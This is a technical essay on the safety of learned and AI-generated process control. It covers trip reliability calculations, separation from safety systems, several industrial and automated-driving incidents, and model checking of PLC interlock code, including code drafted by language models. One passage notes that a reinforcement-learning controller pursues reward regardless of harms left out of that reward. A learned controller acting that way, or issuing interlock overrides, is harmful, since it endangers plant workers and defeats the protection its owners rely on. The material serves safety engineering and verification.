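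The column's controller writes a pair of setpoints every five minutes, or about 105,000 pairs a year. To keep demands to no more than 0.1 a year, it must bring the column to its trip with fewer than one pair in a million. Its errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. If it is wrong about the condenser's capacity in hot weather, it may repeat the same error every afternoon of a heatwave, even when all its hardware is working correctly.

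Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, an unsigned engineering text, lists three kinds of support for a claimed failure rate: operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis, and industry data. A new learned controller has little such operating experience, and reliability analysis and industry data mostly describe hardware.

A learned controller could lower the demand rate if it holds the column steadier than the operators did, since operators choose bad setpoints too. But an owner who relies on this needs plant records to support it.

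The demand rate can also rise without any failure. Spare condenser capacity costs money, so a good optimiser uses it up. Suppose the column used to run at 5 bar, and a disturbance that added 1.2 bar raised it to 6.2 bar and set off an alarm. If the optimiser lets the pressure settle at 5.8 bar, the same disturbance raises it to 7 bar and trips the column. Clause 8.2.2 covers only failures, so the owner has to estimate this effect separately.

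### How reliable the column's trip has to be

Suppose that the company tolerates a rupture from excess steam with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years, and that the relief valve fails one time in 100. The alarm gets no credit because the pressure can pass from 6 to 7 bar before a busy operator responds. The trip's permitted probability of failure on demand is then

*P* = 2 × 10⁻⁵ / (*D* × 0.01)

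With 0.1 demands a year, *P* is 0.02, so the trip may fail on up to 2% of demands, which is in the SIL 1 range. The optimiser runs nearer the limit, which raises the rate to 0.5 demands a year. *P* then falls to 0.004, which requires SIL 2, so the existing trip is no longer adequate.

Whether a given design meets the target depends on its failure rate and on how often technicians test it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, and *T* the time between tests. The chance that the trip has already failed grows from almost zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. Its average is

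*P* ≈ λ*T* / 2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the whole chain of transmitter, logic and valve (one failure in 57 years), yearly tests give a *P* of 8.8 × 10⁻³. That is within the SIL 2 range but more than twice the maximum of 0.004 for the column at 0.5 demands a year. An engineer who compared only the SIL labels would accept a trip that misses the target. Testing every six months gives 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is still slightly too high. Testing every three months would be enough, but each full test closes the steam valve and interrupts production.

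The alternative is to install two complete chains, either of which can stop the steam. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement. For independent failures, the chance that both chains have failed by time *t* after a test is about (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval. Some causes disable both chains at once, for example a batch of faulty valves or a technician who miscalibrates both transmitters. If β is the share of failures with such a common cause, then

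*P* ≈ (λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

With β at 5% and yearly tests, the first term is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. Common-cause failures account for about four-fifths of this total, though they are only a twentieth of all failures. Adding a third chain would reduce the first term but leave the second almost unchanged.

| Demands a year | Trip may fail | Required level | One chain (0.88%) | Two chains (0.054%) |
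|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | SIL 1 | Meets the target | Meets the target |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | SIL 2 | Misses it | Meets the target |
| 1 | 0.2% | SIL 2 | Misses it | Meets the target |

These probabilities leave out systematic faults, such as mistakes in the trip logic. As Lundteigen warns, they also depend on uncertain data and on assumptions about how well the tests work.

### Assuming the worst about the controller

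An owner who has no credible demand rate can assume the controller misbehaves constantly and size the trip by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. If the learned controller drives the pressure to 7 bar every day, the trip will be needed within a day of any failure, and the relief valve will then have to act. The relief valve therefore faces one demand for each trip failure, however many demands the trip has handled.

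To keep ruptures below 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year with a relief valve that fails one time in 100, the trip can fail dangerously at most 2 × 10⁻³ times a year. That is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range for frequent demands. A single chain with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ fails about nine times too often. Two chains fail together at a rate of roughly

βλ + λ²*T* = 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.35 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

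and so meet the target with some margin. On these figures, the doubled trip protects the column against overpressure however bad the setpoints are.

The margin is thin: at a β of 10%, the doubled trip would just miss the target, and β is usually judged rather than measured. The calculation also assumes that technicians repair the trip after every failure before anyone restarts the column, and that frequent closing does not wear out the shutoff valves. Nobody would keep a controller that shut the column down every day, but this worst case is useful because it does not depend on any estimate of the controller's quality.

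### What has to be separate

Every result so far depends on the trip working when the controller fails. IEC 61511 requires an owner who does not qualify the basic control system as a safety system to keep it separate enough to leave the safety system's integrity intact. On the column, that affects five things:

| Item | What could go wrong if both systems shared it | Arrangement on the column |
|---|---|---|
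| Sensors | A transmitter that reads low makes the controller add steam and hides the high pressure from the trip | The trip has its own pressure transmitters and connections to the vessel |
| Logic | One crash or faulty update stops both systems | A safety PLC runs the trip and nothing else |
| Valves | A control valve that sticks open causes the high pressure and cannot stop it | Separate shutoff valves stand in the same steam line |
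| Power | A supply fault disables control and protection together | A spring closes each shutoff valve when its power or air supply fails |
| Write access | A bad command changes the trip point or holds the valve open | The learned controller has no route by which to write to the safety PLC |

IEC also requires a manual way to operate the final valves independently of the safety logic, such as an emergency stop button, unless the safety specification directs otherwise.

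Clause 11.2.10 of the standard's 2003 edition allows the control system to use a safety device whose failure would cause a demand on the safety system, provided an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. According to the accompanying note, a failure of the shared device creates the demand and may at the same moment leave the safety system unable to respond.

Developers of learned controllers can easily run into this problem, because they tend to want every available measurement as an input. A controller that relies on the trip's pressure transmitters can be misled by the same fault as the trip, even if it changes nothing in the safety system. If one of the transmitters drifts low, the controller will boil the column harder and the trip will not detect the rise in pressure. The controller should use its own transmitters. A separate program can compare the two sets of readings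 and raise an alarm when they disagree.

Some dependencies do not appear on any wiring diagram. One check in IEC is whether the same process material could plug both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors. Training a learned controller adds another dependency. Suppose engineers train the network on a simulator and use the same simulator to decide how quickly the trip must close the steam valve. If the simulator underestimates how fast the pressure rises, the network will overheat the column and the trip will close the valve too late.

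### Buncefield, 2005

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows that two physically separate layers can both be out of action. According to *Buncefield* (2011), by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, Tank 912 was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, its level gauge stuck. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all three used the gauge's reading, so none sounded. A LOPA would have counted them as one layer at most.

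The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines, but it did not work either. At about 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. The lowered position was useful only on switches that detect low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installers apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

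The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that each test leaves the equipment working. At Buncefield the test could leave the switch disabled, with a probability of failure on demand of 1. A calculation from component failure rates would not have revealed this. The supplier later added a pin that stops the lever from going below its working position.

The demand on the protection had also grown. Throughput at the site had risen fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors relied on the alarms to control routine filling, sometimes letting the level rise past the highest alarm. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and one supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. An optimiser that keeps a column close to its alarm limits continuously places the same kind of demand on the next layer of protection.

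The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* gave priority to keeping fuel inside the tank and called for high-integrity systems to do it.

### The Triton intrusion, 2017

Failure rates do not account for deliberate attempts to disable the protection. In June and August 2017, intruders used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The intruders moved through the business and plant networks to the safety system, where the malware gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers.

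Bugs in the malware then caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* reports that a US indictment alleges two automatic shutdowns and says the malware's designers meant the plant to look normal while it operated unsafely. The plant had a separate safety system, but a network path led to it.

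According to ICS-CERT's *ICSA-18-107-02*, a US government security advisory, the malware also needed the controller's key switch to be in the "PROGRAM" position. Turning the key out of that position after each change would have blocked this attack. The FBI recommends auditing the keys, locking the cabinets, and showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is set to "PROGRAM". It also advises putting the safety system on an isolated network and using a one-way gateway for any application that needs its data.

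A one-way gateway suits a learned controller that needs to know whether the trip has acted. It lets the trip's status out and physically prevents commands from going in, whereas a firewall rule depends on software that someone can reconfigure. This matters more with a learned controller because its servers, software libraries and supplier updates give an intruder more ways into the plant. An owner should assume that an intruder who takes over the controller will write the worst setpoints the controller can write. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, according to Kenexis.

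### Hazards that no trip covers

A trip responds to one measured quantity, so even a perfect one doesn't protect against every hazard. Some hazards are combinations of states that are individually safe. IEC requires the safety specification to identify these, and gives the example of several relief valves discharging to one flare. Suppose a single learned controller runs six columns and overestimates the cooling capacity of their condensers on the same hot afternoon. The flare can handle the discharge from any one relief valve, but all six at once may overload it. Six separate LOPAs would not reveal this hazard because each is done on the assumption that the other five columns are operating normally.

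Other damage happens within the limits. A controller that cycles the temperature every few minutes can fatigue the metal of the reboiler without triggering an alarm. One that holds the column at an unusual temperature may speed up corrosion or let an unstable impurity collect on a tray. Reinforcement learning makes such damage more likely because it searches for whatever earns the most reward, regardless of any harm its designers left out of that reward. Limiting how far and how fast the setpoints can move helps reduce fatigue. The plant needs inspection and sampling to catch corrosion and impurities.

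Trips may also be unavailable in some modes. Operators often have to bypass a low-flow trip to start a pump, since the flow is zero until the pump runs. A learned controller that depends on that trip for safety in normal running lacks this protection during start-up, so operators should keep the controller switched off until the trip is back in service.

### False trips and the Uber crash, 2018

Adding protection also adds unnecessary shutdowns. If each of the column's trip chains closes the steam valve by mistake once in 20 years, two chains will do so about once in 10 years. Engineers can reduce these false trips by using three transmitters and tripping only when at least two call for it, so that one faulty transmitter neither stops the column nor prevents a real trip. IEC 61511 requires the specification to set a maximum rate of false trips.

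Shutdowns are expensive, and restarts can be hazardous. Kenexis describes fired heaters, which heat liquid in tubes that can burst if the flow stops. Restarting a heater after a trip means purging the firebox and relighting the burners, and may upset the units downstream. If the tubes can withstand it, some companies therefore delay the trip and have the basic control system turn the flame down to a minimum first.

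The column's automatic steam cutback at 6 bar works in a similar way. If it has its own transmitter and valve and is credited with the full factor of 10, it reduces demands on the trip from 0.5 a year to 0.05. The trip may then fail on 4% of demands, which brings its requirement back to SIL 1. The learned controller must not be able to cancel the cutback.

Fear of false alarms can also lead designers to weaken protection. In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

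Uber's automated driving system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit a woman at 39 mph, but it held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. It was designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

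The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without replacing all of its capabilities.

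The remaining protection was a human operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. Crediting an operator as a protection layer would have been hard to justify, because the job was to watch a system that rarely needed intervention.

The column avoids a conflict like the one over the brakes by having separate valves in series. Steam flows only when the control valve and the shutoff valves are all open, so the trip can stop the steam whatever the learned controller commands, and no software is needed to arbitrate between their commands. Uber later made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving.

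## Specifying and proving the interlock logic

The failure probabilities calculated for the column's trip do not cover mistakes in its program. To find such mistakes, engineers need a precise statement of what the trip must do and a way to check the program against it. Interlock programs are short and consist mostly of true-or-false conditions, so a computer can often check every possible input, which amounts to a mathematical proof.

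### Writing down what the trip must do

Process engineers often specify interlocks in a cause-and-effect matrix, a table with the dangerous conditions down the side and the protective actions across the top. A small one for the distillation column might look like this:

| Cause | Close steam valves | Close feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 7 bar | X | X |
| Liquid level at the bottom too low | X | |
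| Liquid level at the bottom too high | | X |
| Emergency stop pressed | X | X |

Any one cause marked under an action is enough to trigger it. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller notation in which causes with the same label must occur together and an N negates a condition. A matrix in that notation can express rules such as "act if A and B are both true, or if C and D are both false". Part 2 of IEC 61511 recommends these matrices, along with state machines and logic diagrams.

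A matrix suits logic without memory, where the outputs depend only on the present inputs. The steam trip has memory, because it stays tripped after the pressure falls until an operator presses reset. The matrix above does not define what should happen if someone presses reset while the pressure is still high. For such cases, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a second kind of table, which lists the conditions that set each output and the conditions that clear it. Whoever writes the table has to state which condition takes priority if both hold, or explain why both can never hold at once.

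The same paper divides the work among three teams, following the requirement in IEC 61511 that an independent body validate critical software. Requirement engineers, who know the plant, write the specification. Programmers implement it, and verification engineers compare the program with the specification and report every discrepancy to the requirement engineers. If one person wrote both the specification and the program, a misunderstanding about the reset button would probably appear in both, and the comparison would not reveal it.

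### A trip with one wrong line

A programmer who knew only that high pressure trips the steam and that reset clears the trip might write this:

```
Trip := Trip OR PHigh;
IF Reset THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;
Steam := Demand AND NOT Trip;
```

`PHigh` is true when the pressure is above 7 bar, `Demand` is true when the basic control system calls for steam, and `Steam` holds the shutoff valves open. The main safety requirement is that, at the end of every scan, if `PHigh` is true, `Steam` is false.

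The program breaks this requirement in a single scan if `PHigh`, `Reset` and `Demand` are all true. The first line sets `Trip` to true, the second sets it back to false, and the third opens the steam valves at high pressure. This is the same fault as the misplaced brackets in the earlier version of the trip, but spread over two lines that each look reasonable.

An ordinary acceptance test follows the sequence that operators expect:

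| Step | `PHigh` | `Reset` | `Demand` | Steam | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | false | false | true | on | Yes |
| Pressure rises | true | false | true | off | Yes |
| Pressure falls | false | false | true | off | Yes |
| Operator resets | false | true | true | on | Yes |
| Reset at high pressure (not in the test) | true | true | true | on | **No** |

The first four steps execute every line and take both branches of the `IF`, so a tool that measures test coverage could report that the test was complete. With three inputs and one stored value there are only 16 cases, so a tester could try them all, but real interlock programs have far too many cases for that.

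The repair is to accept a reset only when the pressure is normal:

```
IF Reset AND NOT PHigh THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The proof is now short. If `PHigh` is true, the first line makes `Trip` true whatever it was before. The second line cannot clear it, so the third line turns the steam off whatever the value of `Demand`. The argument doesn't depend on earlier scans, so the requirement holds in every scan.

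But this requirement does not cover a jammed reset button. If the button sticks in the pressed position, the repaired program clears the trip as soon as the pressure falls to 7 bar, and the steam comes back on without an operator deciding to restart it. Preventing this takes a second requirement, that steam stays off after a trip until someone presses the button again. The program must then respond only to a new press and ignore a button that is held down.

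### How a model checker finds the fault

Model checking automates this kind of argument. The engineer supplies the program and a requirement, and the checker searches every behaviour of a mathematical model of the program for one that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, which lists the values of the variables at each scan.

The checker leaves the inputs free, which means that in each scan every input may take any value, whatever the physics of the plant or the habits of its operators. In the column's trip, `Demand` is free. It depends on loops whose setpoints the learned controller writes, so the proof covers every sequence of demands that any controller could cause, however erratic. The verification engineer needs no model of the neural network or language model, and retraining it does not affect the proof. (Proofs about the network's own behaviour need different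 methods.)

Free inputs also produce false alarms, because some input combinations never occur in the plant. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give the example of a program module whose input comes from another module and is always false. A checker that examines the first module alone will also try the value true and report a violation. Engineers prevent this by adding an assumption about the input, but a wrong assumption can hide a real fault. If they assumed that `PHigh` and `Reset` are never true together, the faulty trip would pass the check.

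**Bounded checking** is the simplest kind of search. The checker places *k* copies of the program end to end, one for each scan, each with fresh inputs. It converts the chain into a logical formula that is true only if some scan breaks the requirement, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. One copy is enough to find the fault in the trip example.

A bounded check covers only the scans up to its bound. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore advise using at least one more scan than the longest timer delay divided by the scan time. If a trip waits 60 seconds and each scan takes 100 milliseconds, the checker needs at least 601 scans. With only 100, the timer would never expire, and the checker would miss any violation that occurs after the delay.

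**k-induction** can prove that a requirement holds in every scan. The checker verifies the requirement for the first *k* scans after power-up. It then tries to show that if the requirement holds for any *k* consecutive scans, starting from arbitrary stored values, it must also hold in the next one. If both checks succeed, the requirement can never fail, because its holding in each later scan follows from the *k* scans before it.

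The choice of *k* matters when the program stores readings from earlier scans. Suppose the pressure signal is noisy, so the engineer makes the trip wait for three high readings in a row, and the program stores the last two. The requirement is now that steam is off after three successive high readings. With *k* = 1, the second part covers only two scans, so one of the three readings falls before the window. The checker can then start from a state in which that reading was high but was stored as low. The real program can never reach this state, but a two-scan window doesn't exclude it, so the proof fails. With *k* = 2, all three readings fall inside the window, where the program itself stores them, so the proof succeeds.

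Both methods can run into state explosion, in which the number of cases grows too fast for the checker to handle. Each true-or-false input doubles the number of combinations, and each 16-bit input multiplies it by 65,536. *Use of formal methods to verify PLC code*, a CERN presentation by Fernández Adiego, calculates that a program with only four 16-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations. Timers often add to the problem because each one stores a number that changes from scan to scan. The column's trip avoids most of it by comparing the pressure with 7 bar once and using only the true-or-false result from then on.

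### PLCverif and the CERN interlocks

The physics laboratory CERN has used model checking on PLC programs for more than ten years, because its accelerators and magnet test stands need interlocks much as a chemical plant does. Its tool, PLCverif, translates a program for Siemens PLCs into a mathematical model, removes the parts that cannot affect the requirement being checked, and passes the rest to one of several existing model checkers.

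PLCverif's users can state requirements without writing mathematical logic. *PLCverif Re-engineered*, by Darvas, Blanco and Molnár, describes how they can instead fill in the blanks in ready-made sentences, such as one requiring β to be true at the end of a scan whenever α is true at the end of that scan. For the column, α is `PHigh` and β is `NOT Steam`. Users can also insert conditions, called assertions, as special comments in the program.

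One early application was SM18, a facility where CERN tests superconducting magnets. The hazards there include very cold liquids, vacuum and powerful electrical converters. Fernández Adiego describes a safety program of about 2,000 lines with 240 true-or-false inputs, or about 10⁷² combinations. The engineers wrote some 30 verification cases, and PLCverif checked each assertion in one to two minutes on average. It found mistakes in both the specification and the program. He adds that CERN has found such problems even in well-tested systems already in operation.

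The program for a larger test stand, where CERN tests magnets with the German research centre GSI, had about 10,000 lines and 163 assertions, some of them 10,000 characters long. Checking the key safety functions took less than 15 minutes, and checking everything took about four hours. Darvas and colleagues attribute 17 issues directly or indirectly to the work, including critical flaws in the safety logic. The model checker did not find all 17, because people noticed some of them while formalising the requirements and reviewing the code.

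Many plants install one general trip program on several units and adjust it with configuration settings. At CERN, the system that keeps people out of the Super Proton Synchrotron while the beam is on runs the same program in 16 access zones with different settings. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let the settings vary freely along with the inputs, so each proof covered every possible configuration. For one function, with about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations, PLCverif proved all 16 cases in 41 seconds.

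The checker found several discrepancies in another function of the same system. One came from a variable missing from the written specification, and another was a program bug that the developers corrected before the system went into service. Some functions with more inputs and settings were too large to check.

### Independent teams at GSI

GSI asked CERN to verify the complete program of its personnel access system, which keeps people away from particle beams and their radiation. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team checked it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had entrusted another with formally verifying a complete safety-critical PLC project.

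The teams corrected discrepancies until the program matched the formal requirements. The paper sorts the discrepancies from CERN's projects by cause but does not count them. The most common cause was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement did not describe it. Priority conflicts were among the main examples. One rule would set an output, another would clear it, and no rule covered the case where both applied. The faulty steam trip had the same kind of gap, which was dangerous because the programmer filled it incorrectly.

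A discrepancy is therefore not necessarily a bug, and the number of discrepancies a project reports is a poor measure of how unsafe its program was. Resolving them is still useful, because the next programmer to modify the system will work from the written requirement.

### Overriding interlocks at ITER

Operators sometimes have to disable an interlock, for example during maintenance. ITER, the international fusion project, designed a protocol for doing this remotely. The supervisory computer sends three coded messages, and the PLC overrides the interlock only if all three arrive in the right order within a time limit.

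*Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications* (Fernández, Darvas and colleagues) checked the PLC's side of this protocol, a program of about 1,500 lines with more than 150 variables. After some manual simplification, such as shrinking the integers, the first result took 29 seconds. It showed a violation, which was harmless because the requirement had ignored messages meant for other PLCs.

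Later counterexamples were more worrying. In some, the PLC overrode a critical signal even though some messages had arrived out of order. In others, it carried out the override despite an operator's request to abort. When the paper appeared in 2017, ITER's designers had not yet decided whether these were real faults, gaps in the specification or errors in the model. The analysis did not cover the supervisory software, which has its own checks.

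On the column, an override command would bypass the trip, and the proof that high pressure implies no steam would not cover this unless the interlock model included the override. An owner who connects a learned controller to the supervisory system therefore has to find out whether the controller could send override commands. If it could, the interlock model should include them as free inputs.

### Faster proofs for programs with timers

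PLCverif has two limitations that matter to ordinary plants. First, it reads Siemens languages, so engineers have to export ladder diagrams as text before they can check them, and it does not support every instruction. Second, its usual checker for large programs, CBMC, is bounded. PLCverif can use nuXmv for unbounded proofs, but one nuXmv mode stores sets of states as graphs called binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which can become unmanageably large when a program contains timers.

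ESBMC-PLC+, published by Dantas and colleagues in June 2026, reads structured text and ladder diagrams in a standard exchange format, and uses k-induction. Its solver treats a timer's value as an unknown 16-bit number and checks all possible values together. The table gives the times for the correct version of each test program.

| Program | Timer or counter variables | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv with BDDs |
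|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.04 s | 86 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.19 s | 86 s |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.19 s | No result after 120 s |

ESBMC-PLC+ was about 400 to 2,000 times faster on the programs with two timer variables, including the versions with deliberate faults. There was little difference on the programs without timers. CERN's proof over 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations took 41 seconds, less than half the time nuXmv needed for a bottle-filling program with two timers, so the number of combinations alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The numeric values that a program carries from scan to scan seem to matter more.

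The programs in this comparison had only 4 to 21 rungs, and Dantas and colleagues used their own translator to prepare them for nuXmv. They could not try CERN's programs, which are proprietary and written in a Siemens dialect. The results are still promising for process plants, where trip logic often includes timers for delays and start-up bypasses. PLCverif remains the better-tested tool and can express requirements that ESBMC-PLC+ cannot, such as "the motor eventually starts".

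Either tool can check a program whoever wrote it, including one drafted by a language model.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a model of the program meets a written requirement, but the requirement may be wrong. One example in the ESBMC-PLC+ paper appears to show this by accident. In that example, motor A runs first, and after a delay the program stops it and starts motor B. The first requirement forbids the motors from running together, and the second forbids motor B from running while motor A is off, so together they forbid motor B from ever running.

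The checker reported a violation of the second requirement, which Dantas and colleagues call a real safety defect that lasts for one scan. But in the program as they print it, motor B keeps running alone until someone presses stop, which is what the sequence is meant to do. Their proposed guard would not change this. The fault is more likely in the requirement, and an engineer who trusted the checker's result would try to repair a program that was working as intended.

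A requirement can also hold merely because an output never changes. A program that never opens the steam valves satisfies "high pressure implies no steam". An earlier version of the same tool did not model timers in graphical ladder diagrams, so the outputs of a traffic-light program never changed and every safety requirement passed. For the ITER project, Fernández and colleagues guarded against this by having the checker try to prove a false requirement, that nobody could ever override an interlock. They expected the proof to fail and produce an example of a successful override. For the column, the equivalent false requirement is "steam is never on". If the checker proves it, something is wrong with the model or the program.

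Functions supplied by the PLC's manufacturer are another gap, because their code is often hidden. GSI's program often used one that checks whether a device has responded to a command in time. To model it, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran the original in the manufacturer's simulator, recorded its outputs, and wrote about 100 lines of open code to reproduce its behavior. They compared the two over six recorded sequences of 25 scans each. The proof of the whole program therefore depends partly on ordinary testing of this function.

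A more cautious method lets the hidden function return any value. Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez (2022), in *PLCverif*, point out that if the requirement holds even then, it also holds for the real program. If it fails, the engineer has to check whether the real function could return the values in the counterexample.

The proof also doesn't cover hardware. `PHigh` is a bit in the PLC's memory, and it stays false if the transmitter reads 5 bar while the vessel is at 8. `Steam` is only a command, and a stuck valve won't respond to it. The failure probabilities from the previous section cover these faults, so the owner needs both the proof and the calculation, though neither shows that the sensor is in the right place.

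### Taum Sauk, 2005

At the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri, a badly placed sensor and a change to the trip logic together left a reservoir without effective protection against overfilling. The plant pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir when demand for electricity was low and released it through turbines when demand was high. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so only its instruments prevented the pumps from overfilling it. Early on 14 December 2005, water flowed over the wall, the embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a state park and campground.

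*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent panel's report for the US energy regulator, describes two systems that should have stopped the pumps. The first measured the water level with pressure transmitters inside plastic pipes. The owner had not anchored the pipes firmly because it wanted to avoid piercing a new waterproof liner. The pipes had bent and lifted the transmitters, which therefore showed a level of 1,593.7 feet above sea level when the water was already above 1,597 feet.

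The backup consisted of two probes that completed an electrical circuit when water touched them. Originally either probe could stop the pumps. In December 2004 the owner changed the PLC logic so that both had to be wet for 60 seconds. Someone also raised the probes, but the panel found no record of when or why. An internal email suggested that the owner had chosen their height to keep waves from causing false trips.

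| Height in feet | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | The two probes when first installed |
| 1,597.0 | The lowest point of the wall |
| About 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 | The two probes after the failure |

Both probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop, so the higher one determined when that happened, and it was about 0.7 feet above the lowest part of the wall. Hendron and colleagues concluded that the probes were "located too high" to prevent the overflow.

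The changed logic made things worse, though probably not by much. With the probes at their original heights, the changed logic would still have stopped the last pump with nearly nine inches to spare, since one pump took 15 minutes to raise the water by a foot. With the probes raised, the original logic might have stopped the pump when the water reached the lower probe. Most estimates of the peak level in the panel's report lie between about 1,597.4 and 1,597.9 feet, and the panel thought the water most likely did not rise above the higher probe. But water would already have been flowing over the lowest section by the time it reached the lower probe.

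A model checker would have passed the program for pump 1, the last pump running that morning. The panel's tests indicated that this program would have stopped the pump if both probes had stayed wet for a minute. The program for pump 2 contained an error. The owner's lawyers had hired Siemens to analyse the controls, and Siemens (2006) found that this program never received the probe signals, possibly because of a misspelled name. Model checking could have found the error easily, but the error played no part in the failure because pump 2 had already stopped.

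To reveal the fatal fault, the requirement would have had to be that the pumps stop before the water reaches the wall's lowest point. A model that includes the heights of the probes and the wall immediately violates this requirement. The owner had surveyed the wall in November 2004 and knew its lowest point. In October 2005 an employee recorded that the probes were 4 and 7 inches below the top of the wall. This was true where the probes hung, but the wall there was a foot higher than at its lowest point, so both probes were above that point.

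## Checking control code written by a language model

Model checking can be applied to a program regardless of who or what wrote it, so an owner can have a language model write the control program before operation instead of choosing setpoints during operation. The plant then runs ordinary structured text that engineers can read, test and formally verify, and the language model has no connection to the process. For the column, the language model might draft the trip logic, or a program that calculates the temperature setpoint from the pressure and the cooling-water temperature. The finished program cannot read an alarm list or a shift note, so the owner loses the language model's ability to respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

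### From requirement to approved program

An engineer writes the requirement in ordinary language and lists the inputs and outputs. The language model writes a program, and a compiler checks that the code is valid and returns any errors to the model. A model checker then checks the program against the stated properties, and the language model uses any counterexample to revise it. For the faulty steam trip, the counterexample would be the reset at high pressure. The loop ends when every property holds or the permitted attempts run out, and an engineer decides whether to approve the program.

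LLM4PLC (Fakih et al., 2024) combined a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker in such a loop, with a user guiding the revisions. Agents4PLC (Liu et al., 2024) divided the work among language-model agents for retrieval, planning, coding, debugging and validation.

Checks on a program may no longer hold after someone edits it. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards all earlier results after any edit. It checks programs by compiling them and running tests, not with a model checker. In one refinery task, a controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The language model's first program compiled but used the same value for both. A test run that forced low flow produced 2,500 instead of 500, so the model corrected the program and the tool repeated its checks. The robot maker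 KUKA uses the system, which has cut PLC development time by 45% on average, according to internal project reports.

### PLCWorld: generated programs on a simulated plant

A program can compile and satisfy its properties and still fail to do its job. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by connecting generated programs to simulated equipment. After each scan, the simulated devices respond to the program's outputs, and their new positions determine the next sensor readings. Half of the 100 tasks concern motion control, such as stopping a swinging hoist, and half concern material handling, such as passing a workpiece from a gripper to a receiver. Each task runs under several conditions, for example with a slower gripper, which gives 473 cases.

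The scoring covers completion and safety. A program completes a case if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and in a permitted order. It violates safety if it breaks a stated constraint, for instance by moving a device without its interlock. Kim and colleagues checked the scoring with correct reference programs, which completed all 473 cases without a violation, and with 542 deliberately wrong programs, each of which triggered the rule it was meant to break.

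Six models each wrote three programs per task without tools or feedback. Four workflows, all using GPT-5.5, each wrote one program per task. The workflows were AutoPLC, which retrieves example programs and repairs compiler errors, and versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC. The violation rates below cover only cases in which the program was fit to run.

| Model or workflow | Cases completed | Cases with a safety violation |
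|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt, for comparison with the workflows | 61.1% | 19.2% |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 19.4% |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 19.1% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 18.0% |

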